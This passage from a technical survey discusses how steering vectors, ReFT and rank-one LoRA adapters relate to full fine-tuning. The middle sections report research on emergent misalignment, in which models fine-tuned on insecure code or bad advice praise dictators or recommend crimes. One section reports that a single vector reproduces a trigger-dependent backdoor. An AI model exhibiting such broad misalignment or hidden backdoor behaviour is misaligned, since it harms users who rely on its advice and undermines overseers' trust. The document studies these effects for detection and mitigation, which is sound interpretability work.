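Adapters at several layers cause another problem, because the first adapter changes the second's input from x to x + δ. The second then writes b₂ times a₂·(x + δ), and the shift δ usually varies by token even if the first adapter added a constant. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) measured how a constant shift changes as it passes through Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer later, the shifts at individual tokens still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. In later layers the similarity fell, but never below 0.3. The shifts were also nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors trained for those later layers, so the early vector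 didn't simply reproduce the later ones.

An adapter that acts only in certain contexts is also far from constant. If a·x is 1 at 2% of tokens and 0 at the rest, the constant part accounts for only 2% of the mean squared effect. A steering vector with the same average strength would be fifty times too weak at the tokens where the adapter acts, and would also change all the tokens that the adapter leaves alone.

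### Training only a bias

We can test how much a constant vector can achieve by training nothing else. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used RL to train one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at the end of that layer. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer in a marked box. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the vectors add about 0.0016% to the parameter count, according to the published version.

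The table shows accuracy from the first version of the study, for runs whose training and test problems came from the same collection. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model | Problems | Base | Full RL | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% |
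| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 50.4% |

The study also tested each model on the collection it hadn't trained on, for 16 comparisons in all. The vectors scored below full RL in ten, by at most 6.9 percentage points, and above it in five. LoRA recovered most of the larger shortfalls, such as 5.5 of the 6.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream, although LoRA also has more parameters.

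Two of the base models start at around 1%, almost certainly because they rarely give an answer in the required format, not because they can't do school arithmetic. A constant push towards that format could therefore account for much of their improvement. The full RL runs may also be a weak baseline in places. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored seven points lower with full RL than with the vectors, and the researchers tried only a narrow range of training settings.

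*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports a closer match between trained vectors and full RL on harder tests. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% after full RL and 42.9% with a trained vector at every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the scores were 26.4% and 25.8%. The best scores with a vector at only one layer were about 40% for Qwen and 24.7% for Llama.

The share of full RL's improvement that a vector at the last layer alone achieves depends on the baseline. The Qwen base model scored 14.3% when its answers were sampled, as the trained models' answers were, and 24.8% when it always used the most likely token. With the vector, it scored 29.4%, which is half of full RL's improvement over the sampled baseline but only a quarter of its improvement over the most-likely-token baseline. Part of the effect of both RL and the vectors is to make the model's output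 less random.

The last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that an answer began with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added this word to the end of each prompt and used the unmodified base model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In the Llama model the equivalent word was "Step", and adding it worked better than the vector when the most likely token was chosen each time, plausibly because the vector also shifts every later token, where it serves no purpose.

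These results show that constant shifts are nearly enough for the task, but not that full RL makes a constant change. Testing that requires taking a trained adapter or weight difference and measuring how constant its output is.

### Adapters that write along one direction

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts scattered through its fine-tuning data and applies the conclusion to quite different questions. In one task, the training data give distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and the fine-tuned model can then name the city. In another, a model learns a function from examples of its inputs and outputs and can then describe it. In a third, a model learns to choose risky options and can then report that it takes risks.

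Researchers trained rank-64 adapters on the down-projection of a single layer in Gemma 3 12B. To see what an adapter adds, they recorded its output vectors at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1, so the outputs lay almost entirely along one direction, even though the adapter's rank allowed up to 64.

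This result doesn't show that the output is constant. An absolute cosine ignores the length and sign of the vectors, so every rank-one adapter would get a perfect score, including one whose strength has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Wang and colleagues also left out the early tokens because the adapter's output there was sometimes much larger. The abstract's claim that the adapter adds essentially a constant steering vector is stronger than the cosines support.

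In a better test, Wang and colleagues turned the adapter's output into a fixed vector. They used either the average direction or the first principal component of the 20 vectors, and set the length to the adapter's average strength in that direction. On the functions task, these fixed vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. The constant part therefore produced much of the behaviour, and the variation between tokens, or the small components in other directions, probably contributed the rest.

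The finding applies to adapters on one layer. Ordinary LoRA fine-tunes change many layers, so an analyst can't assume they are equally simple. In this study, adapters trained on all layers had negligible accuracy on the function and city questions. Wang and colleagues think single-layer adapters did better because they overfit less.

They also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these did as well as the adapters or better on every task except the backdoor task. For the functions and cities, though, they added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. A rank-one adapter would need a·x to be high at those tokens and near zero elsewhere to add a fixed vector in the same way, which is again the case where a constant accounts for little of the effect. Vectors trained with different random seeds had fairly low similarity to one another, so the direction in any one adapter is only one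 of several that produce the behaviour.

The most surprising experiment tested a backdoor, in which the model had to choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Adding a single vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present, gave nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Context-dependent behaviour therefore doesn't always need an adapter whose output depends on context.

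Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention. Ignoring normalisation, adding v to the residual stream changes a later head's query by W_Q v, where W_Q is the query matrix. This changes the head's attention score for each earlier token by (W_Q v)·k, where k is that token's key. If the change is large only for the trigger's key, the head copies information from the trigger when it is present, and its output changes little when it is absent. Their finding that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the base model's queries at the last token in all layers supports this explanation. But neither the vector nor the LoRA adapter enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, so the vector reproduced the trained behaviour but not the out-of-context reasoning.

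### Steering that depends on the activation

A fixed vector is only the simplest way to change activations. In 2024, Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *ReFT*, introduced representation fine-tuning, which trains small functions of the residual stream h and leaves all the weights frozen. The simpler of their two versions, DiReFT, replaces h with

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + c).

At rank one this is h + w₂(w₁·h + c), a rank-one adapter with a built-in constant, and it becomes an ordinary steering vector when w₁ is zero. The other version, LoReFT, uses

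h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh),

where the rows of R are perpendicular and of length one. It replaces the part of h that lies along those rows. At rank one with W = 0, it sets the component along a direction to a fixed value. If that value is 5, a token with a component of 2 gains 3 and a token with a component of 6 loses 1, whereas a steering vector would add the same amount to both.

LoReFT brought LLaMA-7B to an average accuracy of 80.2% on eight commonsense tasks, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, while training about 1/27 as many parameters. Wu and colleagues took the LoRA score from an earlier paper. Their method edits the residual stream at only some tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and the edit can't be merged into the stream because the stream has no weights. The model's weight matrices don't change, so ΔW is zero and the whole change is stored in a separate file.

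Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive how far such edits can imitate fine-tuning. For small changes to the three matrices of an MLP with input h and neuron activations m, the output changes by approximately

ΔW_down m + W_down[p ⊙ (ΔW_gate h) + q ⊙ (ΔW_up h)],

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and p and q depend on the token. Shifting the input by a small Δh gives only the second part, with W_gate Δh and W_up Δh in place of ΔW_gate h and ΔW_up h. Steering before the MLP therefore has no direct counterpart to the change in the down-projection, while steering after the MLP does. Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the whole block, to include changes in attention as well. In one Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's.

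ΔW_gate h and the other terms vary with the token, so the derivation does not show that fine-tuning is equivalent to a fixed vector. The derivation also neglects squared and higher terms, which matter when the changes are large. Adila and colleagues trained edits that are functions of h, like those of ReFT. With 0.04% of the parameters, these edits came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average.

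The paper also proves that the two kinds of change can express different functions. Consider a block that computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs of 1 and −1 give 2 and −1. Suppose we want 3 and −2 instead. Retraining the block's output weight gives x + αReLU(x), which is −1 at x = −1 for every α. Multiplying the block's output by β = 2 gives the required −2 at x = −1, but 4 instead of 3 at x = 1. Making both changes gives 2(x + ½ReLU(x)), which produces 3 and −2. In experiments, training both together improved results by up to 3.8% over either alone, provided that a constraint kept them from learning the same directions.

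Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA adapters and down-projection updates at one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on tasks that included psychopathic personality traits and power-seeking. As they increased the multiplier m, the model's preference for answers with the trait at first rose in proportion and then levelled off, while its ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer declined. The curves had similar shapes for all three methods. This is weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, because any large enough change to the activations will damage the text, and average curves can't show whether two methods act at the same tokens.

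### Replacing an adapter by its mean

The most direct test of a particular adapter is to replace it with its average output and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The analyst runs the adapted model on held-out prompts, records ΔWx at every token, and averages these vectors to get v. The first token needs separate treatment, because if a·x is 500 there and 5 at each of the other 99 tokens, the mean is 9.95, almost twice the typical value.

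The next step is to remove the adapter, add v at every token instead, and measure the behaviour on a second set of prompts. If the base model shows the behaviour in 4% of answers, the adapted model in 44%, and the base model with v in 36%, then v recovers 32 of the 40 percentage points, or 80%. Several multiples of v are worth trying, because the behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the vector's strength. The prompts should include some where the adapted model behaves normally, since a constant vector may produce the behaviour on those too.

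The analyst then adds the component of ΔWx along v at each token, which restores only the variation in strength between tokens, and after that restores the full output. If the missing 20% returns at the first step, the adapter has one output direction and its input direction determines when it acts, so both directions need interpreting. If it returns only at the second step, the adapter uses other output directions too.

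A useful control is to shuffle the strengths among tokens, which preserves their mean and spread but breaks their connection to the text. If the shuffled version recovers as much of the behaviour as the original, matching the strength to the token doesn't contribute to it.

If several layers have adapters, the analyst should replace them from earliest to latest, measuring each adapter's average output with the earlier replacements in place. For adapters on query, key, gate or up-projection matrices, the average output becomes a bias on that matrix. Even if the behaviour survives this replacement completely, that shows only that a bias is enough, and the bias may still affect the residual stream differently at every token.

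## Training rank-one adapters to study emergent misalignment

An analyst can also make a weight difference simple from the start by training the behaviour again with as few directions as will still produce it, instead of decomposing a fine-tune that changed thousands of directions. A rank-one adapter on a single matrix leaves only an input vector a and an output vector b to interpret. However, the small adapter may learn the behaviour differently from the original fine-tune.

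Researchers have applied this strategy to emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the phenomenon when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, they praised dictators or recommended crimes. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

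### Narrow datasets and a measure of misalignment

Insecure code is an awkward training set for studying emergent misalignment because the best open model trained on it, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for programming, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues therefore replaced the code with three sets of ordinary text: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. In every example, a user asks an innocent question and the assistant gives a harmful answer. Models trained on these sets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent ones more than 99% of the time.

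The usual test has eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, and the model answers each one 50 times. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes answers that may just be garbled.

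Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% misalignment on their eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Nadaf's own judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly measures how often the judge gave one particular score. Rates also depend on whether incoherent answers are included in the denominator. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that one model was misaligned in 6.6% of its coherent answers, or 4.8% of all its answers.

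The generalisation is also less surprising with the new datasets than it was with code, because both the training data and several of the test questions contain requests for advice, for example on how to make money quickly. Turner and colleagues checked that the models weren't just repeating their training subject. About 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers did not concern sport. All the models commonly gave financial answers, and training on the financial data produced fewer of them than training on insecure code did.

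### A single adapter is enough

Turner and colleagues put one rank-one adapter on the MLP down-projection of layer 24 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose this matrix because it writes to the residual stream, where the adapter's vector b acts like a steering vector of varying strength. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on the sports data, 16% after the medical data and 21.5% after the financial data. More than 99.5% of its answers were coherent.

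For comparison, the same researchers trained rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices in every layer, for a total of 336 adapters and 10,752 pairs of directions. The medical version gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time, and the sports version 20.2%. One pair of directions therefore produced nearly the full rate for medicine but less than half for sports.

The single rank-one adapter needed a higher learning rate and a much larger scale. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reused these settings and report α = 256 for the single adapter, compared with 64 for their rank-32 adapters. The multiplier on BA is then 128 times as large if the software divides α by r, or about 23 times as large if it divides by √r. This larger multiplier is part of the reason a single direction can have as much effect as many.

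### The turn during training

Turner and colleagues also followed the adapter during training and found that its direction turned sharply within a narrow window of steps. To measure the turn at step t, they compared the adapter vector five steps earlier and five steps later with its current value:

cos(bₜ₋₅ − bₜ, bₜ₊₅ − bₜ).

If b moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. The same measure can be used for a. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the transition appears both in the parameters and in how misalignment changes with scaling, and it occurs across model families and sizes. This suggested that the model acquires a direction for misalignment at a particular moment.

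Random movement can also produce high values. Suppose b has converged and only jitters around a fixed point, with independent noise at each step. Both differences then contain the same noise from step t, and their expected cosine is about 0.5, compared with about 0 for a random walk. A spike is informative only if b is also moving a good distance at the time. Rao and colleagues therefore excluded steps where the differences were shorter than 0.0035.

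Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the financial data in three phases, training the model on harmful advice, then safe advice, then harmful advice again. They found a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment and did not recur in later phases. The later phases had several peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They concluded that the turn is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

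Their evidence also has gaps. The text compares the spike in the single-adapter run with the misalignment rates of the run that had adapters on all the target matrices, so the two curves may come from different models. It also describes taking vectors from the attention layers, although the original adapter was on an MLP matrix. Nadaf adds that the study reports no repeated seeds or significance test. The replication weakens the claim that the transition is universal but doesn't settle whether the original transition was real.

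Rao and colleagues also found that answer length explained an apparently mechanistic result. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign a misaligned model, which then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when they matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. An adapter trained on data with such a length difference may use part of b to control length, which an analyst could mistake for part of the misalignment.

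Other evidence also suggests that misalignment begins after much of the narrow learning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code had acquired an average of 93% of the skill by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared. The average covers seven combinations of model and seed. In five of them, stopping training early could avoid the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. But a behaviour that grows steadily can seem to appear suddenly when the test counts only answers that score below a fixed threshold.

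Misalignment appears to develop more gradually under a continuous measure. Nadaf took pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions and tracked the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The first training step on insecure code raised this margin slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational framing, and the size of the effect on each question predicted how that question's margin later changed (a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). But a step on harmless chat was even more closely aligned with the margin than the step on insecure code, so much of what the measure detects early on must be something other than misalignment.

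### Nine conditions and nine effects

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Soligo, Turner and two co-authors fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice using nine rank-one adapters, each on the down-projection of a different layer. About 11% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. Each adapter takes the down-projection's input x and adds a learned vector b, scaled by the dot product of x with a second learned vector a, to the output. The researchers describe this as an if–then rule, in which a detects a single condition and b produces an effect. For any token, the nine values of a·x, one per adapter, fully determine what the adapters add to the model.

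To find out whether any of the nine conditions was specifically medical, they sorted answers into four groups: aligned medical, misaligned medical, aligned non-medical and misaligned non-medical. They obtained the medical answers by adding context, such as that the user was a doctor. They then trained logistic regressions, which classify answers using a weighted sum of the nine numbers, to tell pairs of groups apart. All the classifiers were more than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The most accurate, at 69%, separated aligned from misaligned medical answers.

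The classifiers' weights were more informative than their accuracy. To reduce noise, the researchers retrained the classifiers on the tokens that mattered most to the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. Only two adapters had weights far from zero in the classifier that separated medical from non-medical misaligned answers. Six other adapters had substantial weights in the classifier that separated aligned from misaligned answers on other subjects. The researchers inferred that two adapters handle medical misalignment and six handle general misalignment, which leaves one without a clear role.

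These weights alone would be weak evidence of specialisation. The classifiers used a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which tends to keep one adapter and drop the other when two carry the same information. Medical text also activates different neurons from other text, so even a random vector a would probably give somewhat different values for it. A comparison with random vectors, or with an adapter trained on good medical advice, would show how much of the specialisation comes from the subject.

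The steering experiments are better evidence because they change the model. The researchers steered with subsets of the adapters in three ways, and found that the two medical adapters produced a distinct, medical kind of misalignment while the others produced general misalignment. So the model had learned both narrow and general misalignment, and the two were partly separable by adapter. This result comes from one model trained on one dataset. Training nine adapters on the financial data would show whether they also divide into financial and general ones.

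### Removing a direction found in the activations

In the same study, the researchers also looked for misalignment in the activations. They ran a misaligned model on aligned and misaligned answers, averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens of each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. This mean difference gives one direction per layer. Unlike the activation comparisons described earlier, which run two models on the same text, this method compares one model's activations on two kinds of text.

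Adding the direction to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, and the effect was strongest in the middle layers. Projecting each layer's direction out of the nine-adapter model reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 0%. Projecting out a single direction at all layers reduced it to 1%.

A single mean-difference direction from the nine-adapter medical model also reduced misalignment in the 336-adapter sports model, from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two models were trained on different data, so their misaligned behaviour evidently depends on something they share. Nadaf reports that the mean differences from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers, though all the models started from the same checkpoint.

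Part of that similarity may have little to do with misalignment. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and any two averages tend to differ along the directions with the most variation. Drake and Eberstadt correct for this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. In their 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The most similar pair after whitening was code and medicine, with a cosine of 0.27. In a model fully fine-tuned on medical advice, removing its own direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code model's direction did not reduce it. Directions therefore transfer between some datasets but not others.

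### Why b and the activation direction barely overlap

In the single-adapter model, the cosine between b and the mean difference was only 0.04, lower than one would expect if both make the model misaligned. The residual stream has 5,120 coordinates, so the typical chance value is 1/√5,120, or about 0.014. A value of 0.04 is nearly three times that and would arise by chance well under 1% of the time, but it means only 0.16% of b's squared length lies along the mean difference.

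The researchers' first explanation is that the mean difference and b both contain the same relevant direction, m, along with a lot of noise. Let p and q be their respective cosines with m, and suppose the remaining parts of the two vectors are unrelated. The cosine between the two vectors is then pq. If p and q are equal, a cosine of 0.04 means that both are 0.2, so each vector would have just 4% of its squared length along m.

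This explanation predicts that projecting the mean difference out of b removes a share p² of b's component along m, which is 4% if p = 0.2. According to Nadaf, misalignment fell from 17% to 13% when the researchers made this edit. That is a drop of about a quarter, which would fit p = 0.5 and q = 0.08 if misalignment were proportional to the strength of m. But judging by rates such as 11.25% and 0.25%, the samples probably had 400 answers each, which would make the drop only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

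Projecting the same direction out of the residual stream at layer 24 lowered the rate of misaligned responses much more, from 17% to 4%. The adapter is in layer 24, so right after that layer the residual stream equals the base model's stream on the same text plus a multiple of b. The edit to b already removes everything the adapter adds along the mean difference. If the projection was applied right after layer 24, the further fall from 13% to 4% must come from removing what the base model's own weights add along that direction. The misaligned behaviour depends on this direction, but the adapter supplies little of it directly.

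The second explanation is that b and the mean difference are different directions that later layers turn into similar ones. To test this, the researchers steered with each vector separately and recorded how activations in later layers changed relative to the base model. The two sets of changes reached a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40, far higher than with random vectors. Some convergence is expected under any mechanism, because late layers represent the words the model is about to produce and both vectors make it produce similar words. Random vectors may hardly change the model's answers, so a fairer comparison would use vectors that change them in some unrelated way.

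The explanations are compatible, and a training experiment by Nadaf favours a role for later processing. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the original model by having it read the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one. Projecting these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out random directions had no effect. Projecting the extracted directions out of the weight gradient instead left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. Training could apparently produce the same behaviour through weight updates that write to other directions. Projecting the directions out of the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the effect may not be specific to misalignment.

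This result is discouraging for someone who has only the weights. Comparing b with a known misalignment direction would give a cosine of 0.04, which would normally suggest that the two are unrelated, even though b alone makes the model misaligned. Running the model with b, or tracing b's effect through the later layers, reveals more than the direction of b does.

### Why training finds the broad solution

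A model could give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) shows that this narrow solution exists and can also be represented as a linear direction. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it, but training with an added KL divergence penalty does. When the penalty applies to changes in the model's output on subjects outside medicine, it raises the training loss of a broadly misaligned solution.

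The adapter learns a broad solution partly because the training data cover only one subject. A model trained on medical questions isn't penalised for giving bad financial advice, so an input vector that detects medicine would not improve the adapter. Soligo and colleagues go further, claiming that the broad solution is better even on the narrow task. It reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations, and it has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. They take this to mean that pretraining has already made the broad distinction easy to use.

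Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for the same conclusion in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the learning schedule of a narrow fine-tune to see whether training could settle on a different solution, and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This cannot rule out a better narrow solution, but it suggests that ordinary training rarely finds one.

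These results seem to conflict with the finding that models learn most of the insecure-code skill before they become misaligned. Both may be true, because a model can score near the maximum on a test of coding skill before its training loss stops falling, and a broad change might reduce the loss further. It may also matter that code is less similar to the test questions than medical advice is.

### Whether a larger fine-tune learns the same thing

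A July 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt gives the strongest reason to doubt the strategy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA adapters of different ranks, and broad misalignment fell steadily towards zero as the rank increased.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
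| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

With full fine-tuning on the same data, the rate was 0.3%. It stayed near zero across four seeds and a range of learning rates and training lengths, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the low rate. The activations also changed in a different direction. Drake and Eberstadt found that the cosine between the average change in activations and a misalignment direction was 0.17 at rank one, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

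They suggest that a small adapter has too few directions to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it uses a misaligned persona that the model already represents. A large update can learn the narrow skill directly. As evidence, shifting the original model's activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had a slope near zero. After full fine-tuning the slope was −0.004, so the persona no longer helped. But the slope for secure code was −0.37 before fine-tuning, so most of the initial benefit was unrelated to security flaws.

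If this account is right, studying a rank-one adapter trained on insecure code would mislead an analyst about a full fine-tune on the same data. The analyst would find a persona in the adapter and attribute it to the fully fine-tuned model, which had moved slightly away from that persona.

The rank experiment rests on less evidence than the full fine-tuning result. It used one seed per rank, and the same experiment at 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank. The rank-one model was also incoherent in 21% of its answers, unlike the rank-one models of Turner and colleagues, which suggests it was trained less well. Drake and Eberstadt used the rsLoRA scale, α/√r, with α = 64 at rank 32. If they kept α at 64 for every rank, the multiplier fell from 64 at rank one to 8 at rank 64, and some of the apparent effect of rank may come from this change in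 scale.

The pattern doesn't hold for other data either. Turner and colleagues found up to 36% misalignment after fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on their text datasets, and about 10% in Gemma 3 12B after three passes through the data. Their medical adapters gave 16% at rank one on a single matrix and 18.8% at rank 32 on all matrices, so more capacity did not remove the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt measured about 22% after fully fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, and about 24% at 7 billion parameters. They did not train LoRA adapters on that dataset, so they can't say how the misalignment rate for it depends on rank in their set-up. Even for insecure code, the result depends on the model, since Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that full fine-tuning on it misaligns GPT-4o.

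Emergent misalignment is therefore not just a by-product of low rank. But equal rates of misalignment don't show that a rank-one adapter and a full fine-tune work the same way. When Drake and Eberstadt truncated the full medical update to its strongest singular terms, misalignment rose steadily with the number of terms they kept, up to 256 per matrix, and approached the full fine-tune's rate. The same truncation of a model trained on good medical advice left misalignment near zero. The full fine-tune had spread the behaviour over many directions, although a single pair of vectors is enough to produce a similar rate in a smaller model.

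Another of their experiments suggests how flexible full fine-tuning is. While training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, they pushed its activations away from the misalignment direction at every step. The misalignment rate after training was about 50% with the push and about 24% without it. The rate rose in all three seeds, but pushing in random directions did not raise it. The optimiser had apparently compensated for the push by learning a stronger change towards the persona.

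A rank-one adapter can thus show one way to produce a behaviour, and its two vectors are much easier to study than a full update. To test whether a full fine-tune produces the behaviour the same way, one can train adapters at several ranks with matched output strength, trace the effects of each b into the later layers, and compare them with the effects of the full ΔW on the same text. A control adapter trained on good medical advice would show which shared effects come from medicine or from the format of the answers.

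## Training rank-one adapters to study reasoning

A single pair of vectors was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Reasoning, meaning working through a hard problem at length before answering, is a much broader ability. To study it, Ward, Riechers and Shai kept the rank at one but put an adapter on every attention and MLP matrix (*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, 2025).

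Ward and colleagues' base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, has 64 blocks with seven matrices each, so it needs 448 adapters, 256 in attention and 192 in the MLPs. Together they have about 8.4 million parameters, less than 0.03% of the model's. Ward and colleagues trained the adapters using SFT, with five passes through 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length. They tested the result on AIME'24 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (500 easier competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The last two columns of the table give scores after they switched off some of the trained adapters.

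| Test | Base | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tune | Share of gain recovered | Without attention adapters | Without MLP adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

The shares are imprecise, especially for AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. One more or one fewer correct answer would change the 73% share to 82% or 64%.

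### Reading 448 numbers per token

Each adapter produces one value of a·x per token, so 448 numbers describe the whole fine-tune's effect at that token. Ward and colleagues recorded these numbers over the training data and, for each adapter, collected the 64 passages where its number was highest. GPT-5-mini then wrote a label of at most ten words for each adapter and judged whether its passages had one clear meaning.

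About 22% of the adapters were judged cleanly interpretable, roughly the same proportion as for ordinary MLP neurons in the base model, so training had not produced unusually clear directions. But adapters responded more often than neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and the language of reasoning. One responded to the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

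An adapter with no clear meaning of its own may still contribute to several clear patterns. To look for these patterns, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers. It used about 2,000 features, with about 16 active at each token. GPT-5-mini classified 62% of the features in use as cleanly interpretable and another 22% as broad but consistent. The features included one for "Hmm" and one for the sphere volume formula.

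These features are easier to label than single adapters, but their effects are harder to trace. If a feature has strength f and its direction has the value dᵢ for adapter i, it contributes f·dᵢ·bᵢ to the output of that adapter's matrix. One feature can therefore change the output of hundreds of matrices at once. The percentages may be too high, because the same model wrote each label and graded it on the same passages.

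### What an adapter detects and what it causes

A label such as "Wait" describes when an adapter is active, not what it makes the model do. When a·x is high at the token "Wait", the model has already written the word, and the adapter can influence only what comes next. An adapter that causes the model to write "Wait" has to act at the token before it, perhaps a full stop. The adapter that responds to both the word and the punctuation around it could be causing the model to write "Wait" or influencing what follows.

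Ward and colleagues tried to settle such questions by steering with the adapters' directions, but the results were inconclusive. They often needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and the model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait". The backtracking could be a general reaction to badly disturbed activations. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this. Each adapter may also do little alone, with reasoning depending on many acting together.

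Removing one adapter at a time changed the model's predictions most when the adapter was in a later layer, particularly layers 44 to 46 and 62. Adapters on the gate projections had the largest average effect, but an analyst can't translate their output vectors directly into tokens.

Removing all the MLP adapters did more damage than removing all the attention adapters. The difference was large on AIME'24 and MATH500, but only about two questions on GPQA-Diamond. The adapters were also trained together, so removing one group may disrupt the other. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* avoids this problem by comparing adapters trained separately. MLP-only adapters did about as well as adapters on all matrices, while attention-only adapters did clearly worse, even with the same number of parameters. This held for both SFT and RL.

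None of these removals shows that the adapter labelled "Wait" controls hesitation. Showing this would require removing the adapter and counting how often the model hesitates.

### Transcoder adapters and hesitation

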